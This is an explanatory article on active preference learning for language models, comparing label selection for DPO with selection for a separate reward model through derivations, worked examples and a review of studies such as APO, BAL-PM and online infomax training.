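# Choosing which human preferences to label: selection for DPO and selection for a reward model

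## Background: from human comparisons to a trained model

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually adjust its behaviour with human preferences. People see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a training algorithm uses many such comparisons to make the preferred kind of response more likely. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) describes human preference labels as costly to collect, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) adds that the cost is worst in expert fields and in domains with few resources. Candidate responses cost less because language models write them. Melikidze and colleagues generate 30 responses to each prompt, which makes 435 possible pairs, and most of their selection rules pick only one pair per prompt for comparison.

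Active learning means using the current state of a model to choose what to label. The labelling budget is the number of comparisons the annotator will make, and an acquisition rule is the formula used to rank the unlabelled pairs and choose which ones the annotator sees.

In the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, and then train the language model on those scores by reinforcement learning. Many acquisition rules, which select what to label, pick the labels that most improve the reward model. In *ActiveDPO*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) object that the reinforcement-learning step "may fail to fully capitalize on this improvement", so well-chosen labels need not produce a better language model. They propose training with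 direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model or reinforcement-learning step, and choosing labels by the reward that the language model itself implicitly defines. Their main experiments don't test the objection, because they train every model with DPO and never run the reinforcement-learning step.

Testing the argument takes a little mathematics, because DPO and the two-stage pipeline share the same starting assumptions and part ways only later.

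### From comparisons to a reward model

Both methods usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 account of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden true reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

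A reward difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. So an annotator who fits the model picks the worse response about 27% of the time when the difference is 1, and any single label is a noisy measurement of the difference. DPO depends on the fact that the formula uses only this difference, so adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

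To estimate the hidden reward, developers commonly take a copy of the language model and put a linear layer on top that outputs one number. They then adjust the parameters $\phi$ of this reward model $r_\phi$ until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. In symbols, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

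where $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected. If the reward model places the chosen response 1 point ahead, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If it places that response 1 point behind, the pair adds 1.31.

### From a reward model to a policy

The second stage turns scores into behaviour. The policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the model from which training starts. The quantity that developers would like to maximise is the policy value,

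$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses that the policy writes. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

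Nobody can observe $r^*$, so the two-stage pipeline maximises the same expression with $r_\phi$ in its place. Because text consists of discrete tokens, developers cannot differentiate the objective directly through the sampling of responses, and they have usually used a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) criticise PPO for having high variance, being sensitive to its settings, and keeping extra networks in memory that may be as large as the policy. Improving the reward model may not improve the policy, either because the corrected scores hardly affect which policy is best or because PPO fails to find the best policy under those scores.

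### The derivation of DPO

PPO searches for the best policy by sampling responses and adjusting. On paper there is a formula for the answer. Fix a prompt $x$ and take any reward function $r$. Writing out the KL divergence as an average puts both terms of the objective under one expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) - \beta\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

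The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution. It is never negative, but it does not sum to 1. Dividing by its sum over all responses, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that and defines a policy

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With this substitution the whole objective becomes

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r\big) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

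The last term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi_r$ is the best policy, and any other policy's objective value is lower by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi_r$.

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy writes A 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, it writes A more than 99.99% of the time. When $\beta$ is small, a modest difference in reward almost entirely determines which response the policy writes, even if that difference comes from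 an error in the reward.

DPO runs this formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its own optimal policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_r(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term is the implicit reward. For a policy with parameters $\theta$, it is $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is positive for responses that are more likely under the policy than under the reference model, and negative for those that are less likely.

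The second term takes a lot of computation to estimate, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response a language model could write. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it. (Lin and colleagues write $Z(x)$ where Rafailov and colleagues have $\log Z(x)$, but the term cancels either way.) In the two-response example with $\beta = 1$, $\log Z$ is 0.62, and the implicit rewards are 0.38 for A and −0.62 for B. Each is 0.62 below the reward it stands for, so the difference between them is still exactly 1. The terms would not cancel in a comparison between responses to different prompts, because $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt.

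Putting the implicit reward into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\,\Delta_\theta)\big], \qquad \Delta_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Here $\beta\,\Delta_\theta$ is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The formula is the classification loss from the first stage, with the language model in place of the reward model. Training on it requires no sampling or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that dropping the prompt-dependent constant loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by a term depending on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. If the reference model gives every response nonzero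 probability, each family of such functions contains exactly one with the form of an implicit reward. The formulas for DPO and the two-stage pipeline agree, but the two methods agree in practice only under further conditions, which matter a good deal for the claim of Lin and colleagues.

DPO still learns a reward model, contained in the policy network, as Lambert explains in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book on RLHF. He calls the belief that DPO does away with the reward model a common misunderstanding. An acquisition rule for DPO can therefore still use uncertainty about the reward.

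The gradient of the DPO loss shows why the choice of pairs could matter. It weights each pair by $\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$, which is about 0.05 when the implicit reward already places the chosen response 3 points ahead and about 0.95 when it places that response 3 points behind. At this margin, a label that contradicts the model's ranking gets about twenty times the weight of one that agrees with it. Nobody knows which kind a label will be before paying for it, so using an acquisition rule amounts to guessing which pairs will be most useful to label.

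### The active learning loop

DPO in its original form trains on a fixed set of comparisons. Muldrew and colleagues put a loop around it:

1. Draw a large batch of prompts at random.
2. Generate two responses to each prompt with the current policy.
3. Score every pair with the acquisition rule.
4. Send the highest-scoring pairs to the annotator.
5. Train on all the labels collected so far, and start again until the labelling budget runs out.

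In their summarisation experiment, each round draws 2,048 prompts and labels 128 pairs, so four rounds use a budget of 512 labels. They restart training from the original weights each round because they assume that labels cost more than computation. Lin and colleagues draw 1,000 prompts per round, generate three responses to each, and label 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs, continuing from the previous round's weights. *CoAct* (2026) runs its own method and four baselines through the same loop, so they differ only in how they select data. Melikidze and colleagues instead retrain a set of small reward networks each round, using the networks' disagreement to measure uncertainty, and train the policy only afterwards, on the finished dataset.

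Such loops combine decisions that should be treated separately, including which prompts to use and which pairs of responses to compare. Das, in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, collects preferences for the prompts about which the model is most uncertain. Muldrew and colleagues do something similar as a first filter. They draw four or eight times as many prompts as they need and keep those on which the policy's output has the highest entropy, meaning that its probability is spread over many different responses. Estimating the entropy takes eight sampled responses per prompt. Melikidze and colleagues use every prompt in their collection and choose only which two of each prompt's 30 responses to compare.

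Generating new responses is a separate step from selecting which ones to label, though the two often happen in the same loop. Lin and colleagues regenerate the responses in every round so that the pool improves along with the policy. A better pool helps any selection rule, including random choice. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) attributes the surprising strength of random selection partly to the richness of the pools that a current policy generates. If an experiment changes both the selection rule and the regeneration, we cannot tell which of them produced a gain. The comparison by Lin and colleagues has this problem because it runs Das's method in its original form, without regeneration, against rivals that use it.

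Selection before labelling also differs from pruning, which discards part of an already labelled dataset. Pruning may well improve training, but it saves no annotation. Muldrew and colleagues distinguish selection before labelling from RAFT on the same grounds, since RAFT has a reward model score every generated response and then fine-tunes on the best. Melikidze and colleagues compare rules of both kinds. One of them, MaxMin, pairs the best of 30 responses to a prompt with the worst, so a judge must score all 30. The recipe behind the widely used UltraFeedback dataset needs four judged responses per prompt. Random choice needs two, as do the rules that use predicted rewards and their uncertainty. MaxMin therefore needs fifteen times as much judging as random choice to produce the same number of training pairs.

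### Simulated annotators

In most of these experiments, a simulated annotator, either a reward model or a large language model, labels the selected pairs instead of a person. This is partly because newly generated responses have no existing human labels, and partly because the experiments need so many labels. For example, Muldrew and colleagues test four acquisition rules on two datasets with nine random seeds each, and every run needs its own labels.

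They use OpenAI's GPT-4, which they chose after having it and the older GPT-3.5 each judge 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 gave the same judgment both times for more than 90% of the pairs, compared with only about 60% for GPT-3.5. Melikidze and colleagues have a language model rate each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and treat the response with the higher average as the preferred one. Lin and colleagues take labels from publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons.

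Rafailov and colleagues tested how well GPT-4's judgments match people's on summaries of Reddit posts. When the judges compared DPO summaries with PPO summaries, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% to 70% of the time, depending on its instructions, and people agreed with one another 65% of the time. On an easier comparison, the figures were 85% to 86% for GPT-4 and 87% for people. For this task, GPT-4 was about as good as a second human opinion. However, under the simpler instructions it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The Bradley-Terry model does not account for this kind of bias, and more labels will reinforce it instead of averaging it out.

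A simulated annotator is probably also too consistent. A judge that compares two nearly fixed scores will seldom change its choice, whereas a human annotator who fits the Bradley-Terry model picks the lower-reward response more than a quarter of the time at a reward gap of 1. An acquisition rule that does well on clean labels may therefore do worse on noisy ones. The simulated annotator often evaluates the trained model as well. Muldrew and colleagues use GPT-4 for both labeling and evaluation, and Lin and colleagues use a reward model for both, so an acquisition rule can outperform others by helping the model learn the annotator's quirks faster.

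Using a known function to supply the labels has one advantage for testing whether reward improvements reach the policy. The function is the true reward $r^*$, so an experimenter can measure the policy value $J$, which is impossible with human annotators. Rafailov and colleagues do nearly this in an experiment on film reviews. A sentiment classifier defines the true reward, and they plot the reward each policy earns against its KL divergence from the reference model. Lin and colleagues report mainly the average reward, which is only the first term of $J$.

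## Choosing labels to improve a reward model

A reward model's prediction about a comparison can be uncertain for two reasons. The responses may be about equally good, in which case annotators will keep disagreeing however many labels developers buy. Or the model may have had too few labels on similar responses to predict which one people prefer. More labels reduce only this second kind of uncertainty, which statisticians call epistemic, so most acquisition rules for reward models are designed to measure it.

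A predicted probability of 0.5 could mean that people would split evenly on the pair or that the reward model needs more labels to predict their choice. Suppose developers train two reward models on the same labels from different random starting points. If both predict 0.5 for a pair, another label would change little. If one predicts 0.05 and the other 0.95, the average is still 0.5, but a label would be strong evidence against one of them. A standard rule called Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) captures this difference by scoring a pair as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. With natural logarithms, the pair scores 0 in the first case and 0.49 in the second.

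Other rules measure uncertainty about the reward model's parameters. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, one formula converts uncertainty about the weights into uncertainty about any pair. Active Preference Optimization (APO), which Lin and colleagues use as a baseline, relies on this formula.

### How APO chooses a prompt and a pair

Das assumes that the true reward is linear:

$$r^*(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top \theta^*.$$

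Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numbers describing a prompt and a response, for instance the output of a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. The weights $\theta^*$ are unknown. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt $x$, the feature difference is $z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$, and the Bradley-Terry probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ is $\sigma(z^\top\theta^*)$. Fitting the reward model is therefore logistic regression, and a label gives information about $\theta^*$ only along the direction of $z$.

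After $t-1$ labels, APO computes the estimate $\hat\theta_t$ that best fits them, together with a matrix that records how much information they carry in each direction:

$$H_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} \sigma'(z_s^\top\hat\theta_t)\, z_s z_s^\top.$$

The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible. The weight $\sigma'(u) = \sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$ is the variance of the label. It equals 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.045 when the reward difference is 3, so a lopsided pair adds less than a fifth as much information as an even pair with the same feature difference. The confidence width of a candidate pair is

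$$b_t(x,y_1,y_2) = \sqrt{z^\top H_t^{-1} z}.$$

Up to a common factor, this is how far the predicted reward difference could plausibly lie from the true one. Suppose there are two features, $\lambda = 1$, and the annotator has labelled 100 nearly even pairs, all with $z = (1,0)$. Then $H_t$ has 26 and 1 on its diagonal. Another pair with $z = (1,0)$ has a width of 0.20, while a pair with $z = (0,1)$ has a width of 1, so APO would label the second pair.

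In each round, APO finds the widest pair of responses for each prompt and selects the widest of these pairs. The annotator labels it, and APO refits the weights. This repeats until the budget of $T$ labels runs out. APO then averages the weight estimates from all rounds into $\theta_T$, and the final policy answers each prompt with the response that has the highest $\phi(x,y)^\top\theta_T$.

For experiments with language models, Das labels pairs in batches and drops the $\sigma'$ weights from the matrix, so updating it takes less computation. The simplified matrix depends only on the features, which don't change when the encoder is fixed. The annotator's answers therefore don't affect which pairs are selected next, and a developer could choose all the pairs before collecting any labels.

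### The guarantee for the greedy policy

Das measures the final policy by its suboptimality gap, the reward it loses on the worst prompt:

$$R(T) = \max_{x}\max_{y}\,\big[r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,\pi_T(x))\big].$$

With high probability, the gap is at most of order $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the size of $\theta^*$. The constant $\kappa$ is the largest value of $1/\sigma'$ that the assumptions allow. It is 4 if the two responses in every pair have equal rewards, about 22 if reward differences reach 3, and about 22,000 if they reach 10. The number of labels the bound requires for a given gap is proportional to $\kappa$, because annotators' choices between responses with very different rewards give little information about the size of the difference.

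The proof shows how reward error turns into policy error. Take any prompt, and let $z$ be the feature difference between the best response and the one the policy gives. The policy loses $z^\top\theta^*$. It chose its response because $\theta_T$ scored that response at least as high as the best one, so $z^\top\theta_T \le 0$, and therefore

$$z^\top\theta^* \;\le\; z^\top(\theta^* - \theta_T).$$

The reward the policy loses is at most the reward model's error on that one pair. In each round, this error is at most the pair's width times the distance between the estimated and true weights. APO always labelled the widest pair available, so $z$ was never wider than the pair it labelled. The widths of the labelled pairs must shrink on average, because each label adds information in the direction where there was least.

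A theorem does connect better reward estimates to a better policy, though the objection of Lin and colleagues might suggest otherwise. It assumes that the true reward is linear in the features the learner has (an appendix by Das replaces linearity with a broader class of limited complexity) and that the policy always picks the highest-scoring response. A language model trained with PPO doesn't meet the second condition, because it samples from a distribution, the KL penalty holds it near the reference model, and PPO only approximates the best policy. The theorem rules out transfer loss, the part of a reward-model improvement that reinforcement learning fails to turn into a better policy, only because its setting involves no reinforcement learning.

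### Where random prompts fail

Das also constructs a problem on which choosing prompts at random leaves a gap that does not shrink. The problem has two features and $N$ prompts with two responses each. On $N-1$ ordinary prompts, the better response differs from the worse by $z = (1,0)$. On the odd prompt, the difference is $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true weights are $\theta^* = \alpha(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, so the better response has a reward $\alpha/2$ higher on every prompt.

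A learner that draws far fewer than $N$ prompts at random will probably miss the odd one. If it does, and all its labels are correct, the best-fitting weights of length at most $\alpha$ are $(\alpha, 0)$. These weights rank the responses to every ordinary prompt correctly but reverse the order on the odd prompt, where the policy loses $\alpha/2$ in reward. Das sets $\alpha = 2\log(N-1)$, so that each label is correct with probability $1 - 1/N$ and the learner fails with probability at least $1 - 2T/N$. For 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, the failure probability is at least 98% and the lost reward is about 9.2.

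APO avoids this problem within two labels. All the feature differences have length 1, so its first choice is a tie. If it labels an ordinary prompt first, the odd prompt then has the largest width, so APO chooses it next. If both labels are correct, the fitted weights equal $\theta^*$ exactly, because $\theta^*$ points halfway between the two feature differences.

How much this matters depends on what developers want from the policy. The policy value $J$ is an average over prompts, so a loss of 9.2 on one of 10,000 prompts changes it by less than 0.001. Developers who worry about rare, dangerous requests have reason to care about the worst prompt, but if they want generally better answers, APO could use their labels on unusual prompts. Zhao and Jun object to the suboptimality gap partly because it measures only the worst prompt. They also object that it doesn't depend on the order of the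 responses below the best, but this objection is weaker for a policy that returns only the best response.

### Choosing pairs by experimental design

If the annotator's answers do not affect the selection, developers can choose the whole dataset at once. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) does this for a linear reward, using a branch of statistics called optimal experimental design. The goal is to spread $T$ labels over the available pairs so that the largest confidence width is as small as possible, a criterion called G-optimality. An optimisation routine finds a near-optimal spread, the annotator labels the chosen pairs, and the developer fits the reward model once.

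Scheid and colleagues prove that their suboptimality gap, which they call simple regret, shrinks as $d/\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that every selection method has a gap of at least a constant times $d/\sqrt{T}$ on some problem, so no method can do much better in the worst case. The result shows how the gap scales but very little about its size. The theorem requires at least $d^2$ labels, which is a million for 1,000 features. With a million labels, the upper bound on the expected gap is still above 80, though the assumptions already limit any gap to 2. The theorem also assumes a fixed pool. Scheid and colleagues show that no method can bring the gap to zero if an adversary may supply new prompts and responses at every step. This is a reason for caution about theories of loops that regenerate responses each round, although real prompts are hardly adversarial.

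Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use D-optimality, which maximises the determinant of the information matrix

$$\sum_i \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\, z_i z_i^\top,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the predicted preference probability for pair $i$. A larger determinant means a smaller confidence region for all the weights together. The rule favours pairs whose features differ a lot and whose outcome is still in doubt. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. Since their reward model is a small neural network, they treat its last hidden layer as the features and apply the linear theory to that.

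They tested eight acquisition rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, using responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and labels from existing reward models. The D-optimal rule and a variant that takes earlier labels into account gave the best and most stable results, both in ranking 500 responses to each test prompt and in picking the best of the 500. Best-of-N, which takes the top response from a sample of $N$, is the practical counterpart of Das's greedy policy. It maximises the learned reward exactly over the sample without training the language model, so this test cannot detect any loss that occurs during reinforcement learning.

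All eight rules did better when they could also select pairs of responses to different prompts. A separate reward model can learn from such comparisons, but standard DPO can't because the $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms would no longer cancel.

Zhao and Jun argue that G- and D-optimal designs are flawed because they take into account the width of a confidence interval but not where it lies. Suppose the interval for one pair's reward difference runs from 2 to 6, and for another pair from −0.5 to 0.5. A design based only on width would favour the first pair, although its winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun want the model to predict the winner of every pair correctly, so they divide the width of each pair's interval by the size of its reward difference and allocate labels to make the largest ratio small. The first pair, with an estimated difference of 4, has a modest ratio, while the second pair's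 is very large, so their criterion sends many labels to near-ties. They report better reward-model accuracy and better best-of-N results than earlier methods.

### Uncertainty from an ensemble

Neural reward models have no exact formula for confidence widths, so many researchers train several small networks on top of one frozen language model and use the disagreement among their predictions to estimate uncertainty. Copying the whole language model many times would take far too many computing resources.

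In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) used such an ensemble to compute BALD scores. They drew from a pool of more than 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries that people had already labelled, so they didn't need simulated annotators. Plain BALD did no better than random selection because it scores pairs one at a time, while annotators label them in batches, and the highest-scoring pairs often resemble one another. Only about 70% of the prompts in a BALD batch were distinct.

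Melo and colleagues add a second term to the score, which rewards prompts that lie far from those already chosen in the language model's feature space. They update this term after every choice within a batch. The combined rule, BAL-PM, needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on the Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on news summaries, which were absent from the training pool. The reduction on Reddit stayed between 31% and 33% when they replaced the 7-billion-parameter language model with models of 70 and 140 billion. They measured these reductions by the log-likelihood of held-out preferences, which is the negative of the reward-model loss. They did not train a policy, which they leave to future work.

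The clearest sign that learning more about the reward can be the wrong goal comes from Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. For each prompt, they sampled 100 responses from Google's small Gemini Nano model and compared four ways of choosing two of them:

- Passive exploration takes two responses at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with a high predicted reward and ignores uncertainty.
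- Infomax takes the pair on whose outcome the ten members of an ensemble disagree most.
- Double Thompson sampling draws one ensemble member at random and takes its favourite response, then repeats the draw until another member's favourite is a different response.

Thompson sampling comes from the study of bandit problems, in which a learner must find the best option by trial. It picks a response only if at least one reward model in an ensemble scores it highest, so labels go to responses that could plausibly be the best. Melikidze and colleagues include rules of this family in their comparison. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) implements Thompson sampling in the same way, with several reward heads on a frozen language model.

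The simulated annotator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro. It sampled its choices from Bradley-Terry probabilities, so its labels were noisy. If given an average query twice, it would choose the same answer only about 62% of the time. To test each rule, Dwaracherla and colleagues had the resulting reward model pick the best of 100 responses, and the annotator compared this with an ordinary Gemini Nano response. Passive exploration needed 30,000 labels to reach a level that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind.

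Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax keeps refining its estimates for responses that earlier labels have already shown to be poor. This fits Das's proof, in which the greedy policy loses reward only through errors on the pair formed by the best response and the one it picks. Scoring two bad responses more precisely does not reduce those errors. Both rules used an ensemble to improve the reward model, and neither involved reinforcement learning, so the difference between them lay in which errors they reduced.

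### What the studies measured

Most of this work does not go on to train a policy by reinforcement learning, the step that Lin and colleagues doubt. The table includes two studies that do. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) updates an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty after each label. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) applies infomax selection in a full training pipeline.

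| Study | What the acquisition rule targets | How the policy was obtained | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das | Widest confidence interval over all prompts and pairs | PPO (greedy choice in the theory) | Reward-model accuracy and policy win rate |
| Scheid and colleagues | Largest confidence width, with all pairs chosen in advance | Greedy choice, in theory only | Bound on the greedy policy's gap |
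| Shen and colleagues | Volume of the confidence region for the last-layer weights | Best-of-500 | Ranking accuracy and reward of the chosen response |
| Zhao and Jun | Pairs whose winner is still uncertain | Best-of-N | Reward-model accuracy and best-of-N results |
| Melo and colleagues | Ensemble disagreement plus variety of prompts | None | Log-likelihood of held-out preferences |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Responses that may be the best (double Thompson sampling) or ensemble disagreement (infomax) | Best-of-100 | Win rate |
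| Zhou and Biyik | Uncertainty about the reward model's parameters | Offline reinforcement learning | Reward-model quality and policy performance |
| Asghari and colleagues | Ensemble disagreement about which response wins | A variant of the REINFORCE algorithm | Win rate |

None of the eight trained a policy with DPO. Scheid and colleagues propose using their selected pairs for DPO but do not test the idea.

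### Cases in which the trained policy improved

Das ran the full two-stage pipeline twice. In the first experiment, a small language model, GPT-2, completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. APO's reward model was more accurate with 5% of the 5,000 available comparisons than the random-selection model was with 40%. Das then used PPO to train one policy on the APO reward model fitted to 10% of the comparisons, and another on the most accurate random-selection model, which had used 40%. The APO policy won 60:40.

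The second experiment used Gemma 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on Anthropic's dialogue data, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards. The two reward models being compared each had a budget of 2,000 labels, and the APO policy again won 60:40. However, Das deliberately included a high share of close pairs in the pool. Pairs with a reward difference between −1 and 1 made up 56% of the pool, compared with about 43% of the data it was drawn from, and Das says random selection is more likely to do badly on such a pool. The win rates also leave out the KL penalty.

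Even so, the gains in the reward model persisted after PPO in both experiments. How much of the gains persisted is unclear, because Das does not compare the PPO policies with the best possible policies for the same two reward models.

Zhou and Biyik also report that their reward models led to competitive policies. Their tasks come from standard control benchmarks and involve no language model, so the result is only loosely relevant to PPO for text.

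The strongest evidence against the claim of Lin and colleagues comes from Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a reward model of about the same size together, on batches of 64 prompts. For each prompt, the current policy writes 16 responses, and infomax picks the pair on which an ensemble of 100 small networks disagrees most. A simulated annotator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro labels the pair. The reward model learns from the label, and the policy then takes a reinforcement-learning step on the updated reward. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this matched the win rate of an ordinary offline pipeline trained on 200,000. (A much-quoted thousandfold gain at a million labels is an extrapolation from fitted curves.)

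Selection accounts for only part of the tenfold saving, because the offline pipeline collects all its comparisons from the original model, while the new one keeps collecting them from a policy as it improves. Asghari and colleagues therefore also ran an online version that picks two of the 16 responses at random. The infomax version beat it, and they conclude that online updating and uncertainty-guided selection each bring large gains. Both versions train their policies by reinforcement learning, so the comparison is close to a direct test of whether better-chosen labels for a reward model can produce a better language model, and in this case they did.

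Infomax succeeded here after falling behind in the earlier experiment. A likely reason is that Dwaracherla and colleagues always sampled from the same untrained Gemini Nano, which kept producing poor responses. An improving policy produces fewer of them, so infomax wastes fewer labels on them.

The experiment also supports part of the objection, since it shows that reinforcement learning can produce a bad policy even with a good reward model. Asghari and colleagues found that in earlier online methods, the policy's performance collapsed after some number of batches, regardless of what the reward model had learned. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate limited the damage but gave a worse final policy. The policy update normally weights a response $Y$ by $p(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac12$, where $p(Y \succ Y')$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that $Y$ beats the alternative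 $Y'$. Adding a small positive constant to this weight prevented the collapse in their experiment.

Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from preferences, without a reward model, and found the results "not competitive" with their online method. They cite ActiveDPO among the earlier work that made this approach look promising. However, they don't describe the direct methods they tried, so their finding doesn't count as a test of ActiveDPO's acquisition rule.

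## Reward errors that matter to the policy and errors that do not

In the experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues, infomax fell behind even without reinforcement learning. A reward model can become more accurate without making the policy much better, even if the second stage of training always finds the best possible policy. This is because accuracy counts every pair in the test data equally, whereas the policy value $J$ depends mainly on errors among the responses that the trained policy is likely to write. Target mismatch means using labels to correct reward errors that hardly affect $J$. Active learning can allow this mismatch because it usually aims for accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the field, describes active learning as choosing each comparison to improve the accuracy of the estimated reward model.

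### An example with four responses

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D, with true rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of 25%, and $\beta = 1$. A reward model scores the responses 2, 3, 0 and 1. It wrongly ranks B above A and D above C but orders the other four pairs correctly. The developers can fix only one of the two mistakes.

With a uniform reference model and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy for any scores $s$ is their softmax:

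$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{s(y)}}{e^{s(A)} + e^{s(B)} + e^{s(C)} + e^{s(D)}}.$$

The scores are always 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order. Their exponentials are 20.09, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 31.19, so the policy writes the top-scoring response 64.4% of the time and the others 23.7%, 8.7% and 3.2% of the time. Under the faulty reward model, B has the top score and A comes second, so the expected true reward is

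$$3(0.237) + 2(0.644) + 1(0.032) + 0(0.087) = 2.03.$$

The same calculation gives the other rows of this table:

| Reward model | Scores for A, B, C, D | Optimal policy's probabilities | Pairs in the right order | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes | 2, 3, 0, 1 | 23.7%, 64.4%, 3.2%, 8.7% | 4 of 6 | 2.03 |
| A and B corrected | 3, 2, 0, 1 | 64.4%, 23.7%, 3.2%, 8.7% | 5 of 6 | 2.44 |
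| C and D corrected | 2, 3, 1, 0 | 23.7%, 64.4%, 8.7%, 3.2% | 5 of 6 | 2.09 |
| No mistakes | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 64.4%, 23.7%, 8.7%, 3.2% | 6 of 6 | 2.49 |

Both corrections raise accuracy equally, but fixing A and B adds 0.41 to the expected reward, while fixing C and D adds only 0.055. The KL divergence is 0.44 in every row because each policy uses the same four probabilities in a different order, so $J$ rises by the same amounts as the reward. Other overall measures of the reward model are also the same for both corrections. Each correction halves the mean squared error of the scores, and both give the same reward-model loss averaged over all six pairs.

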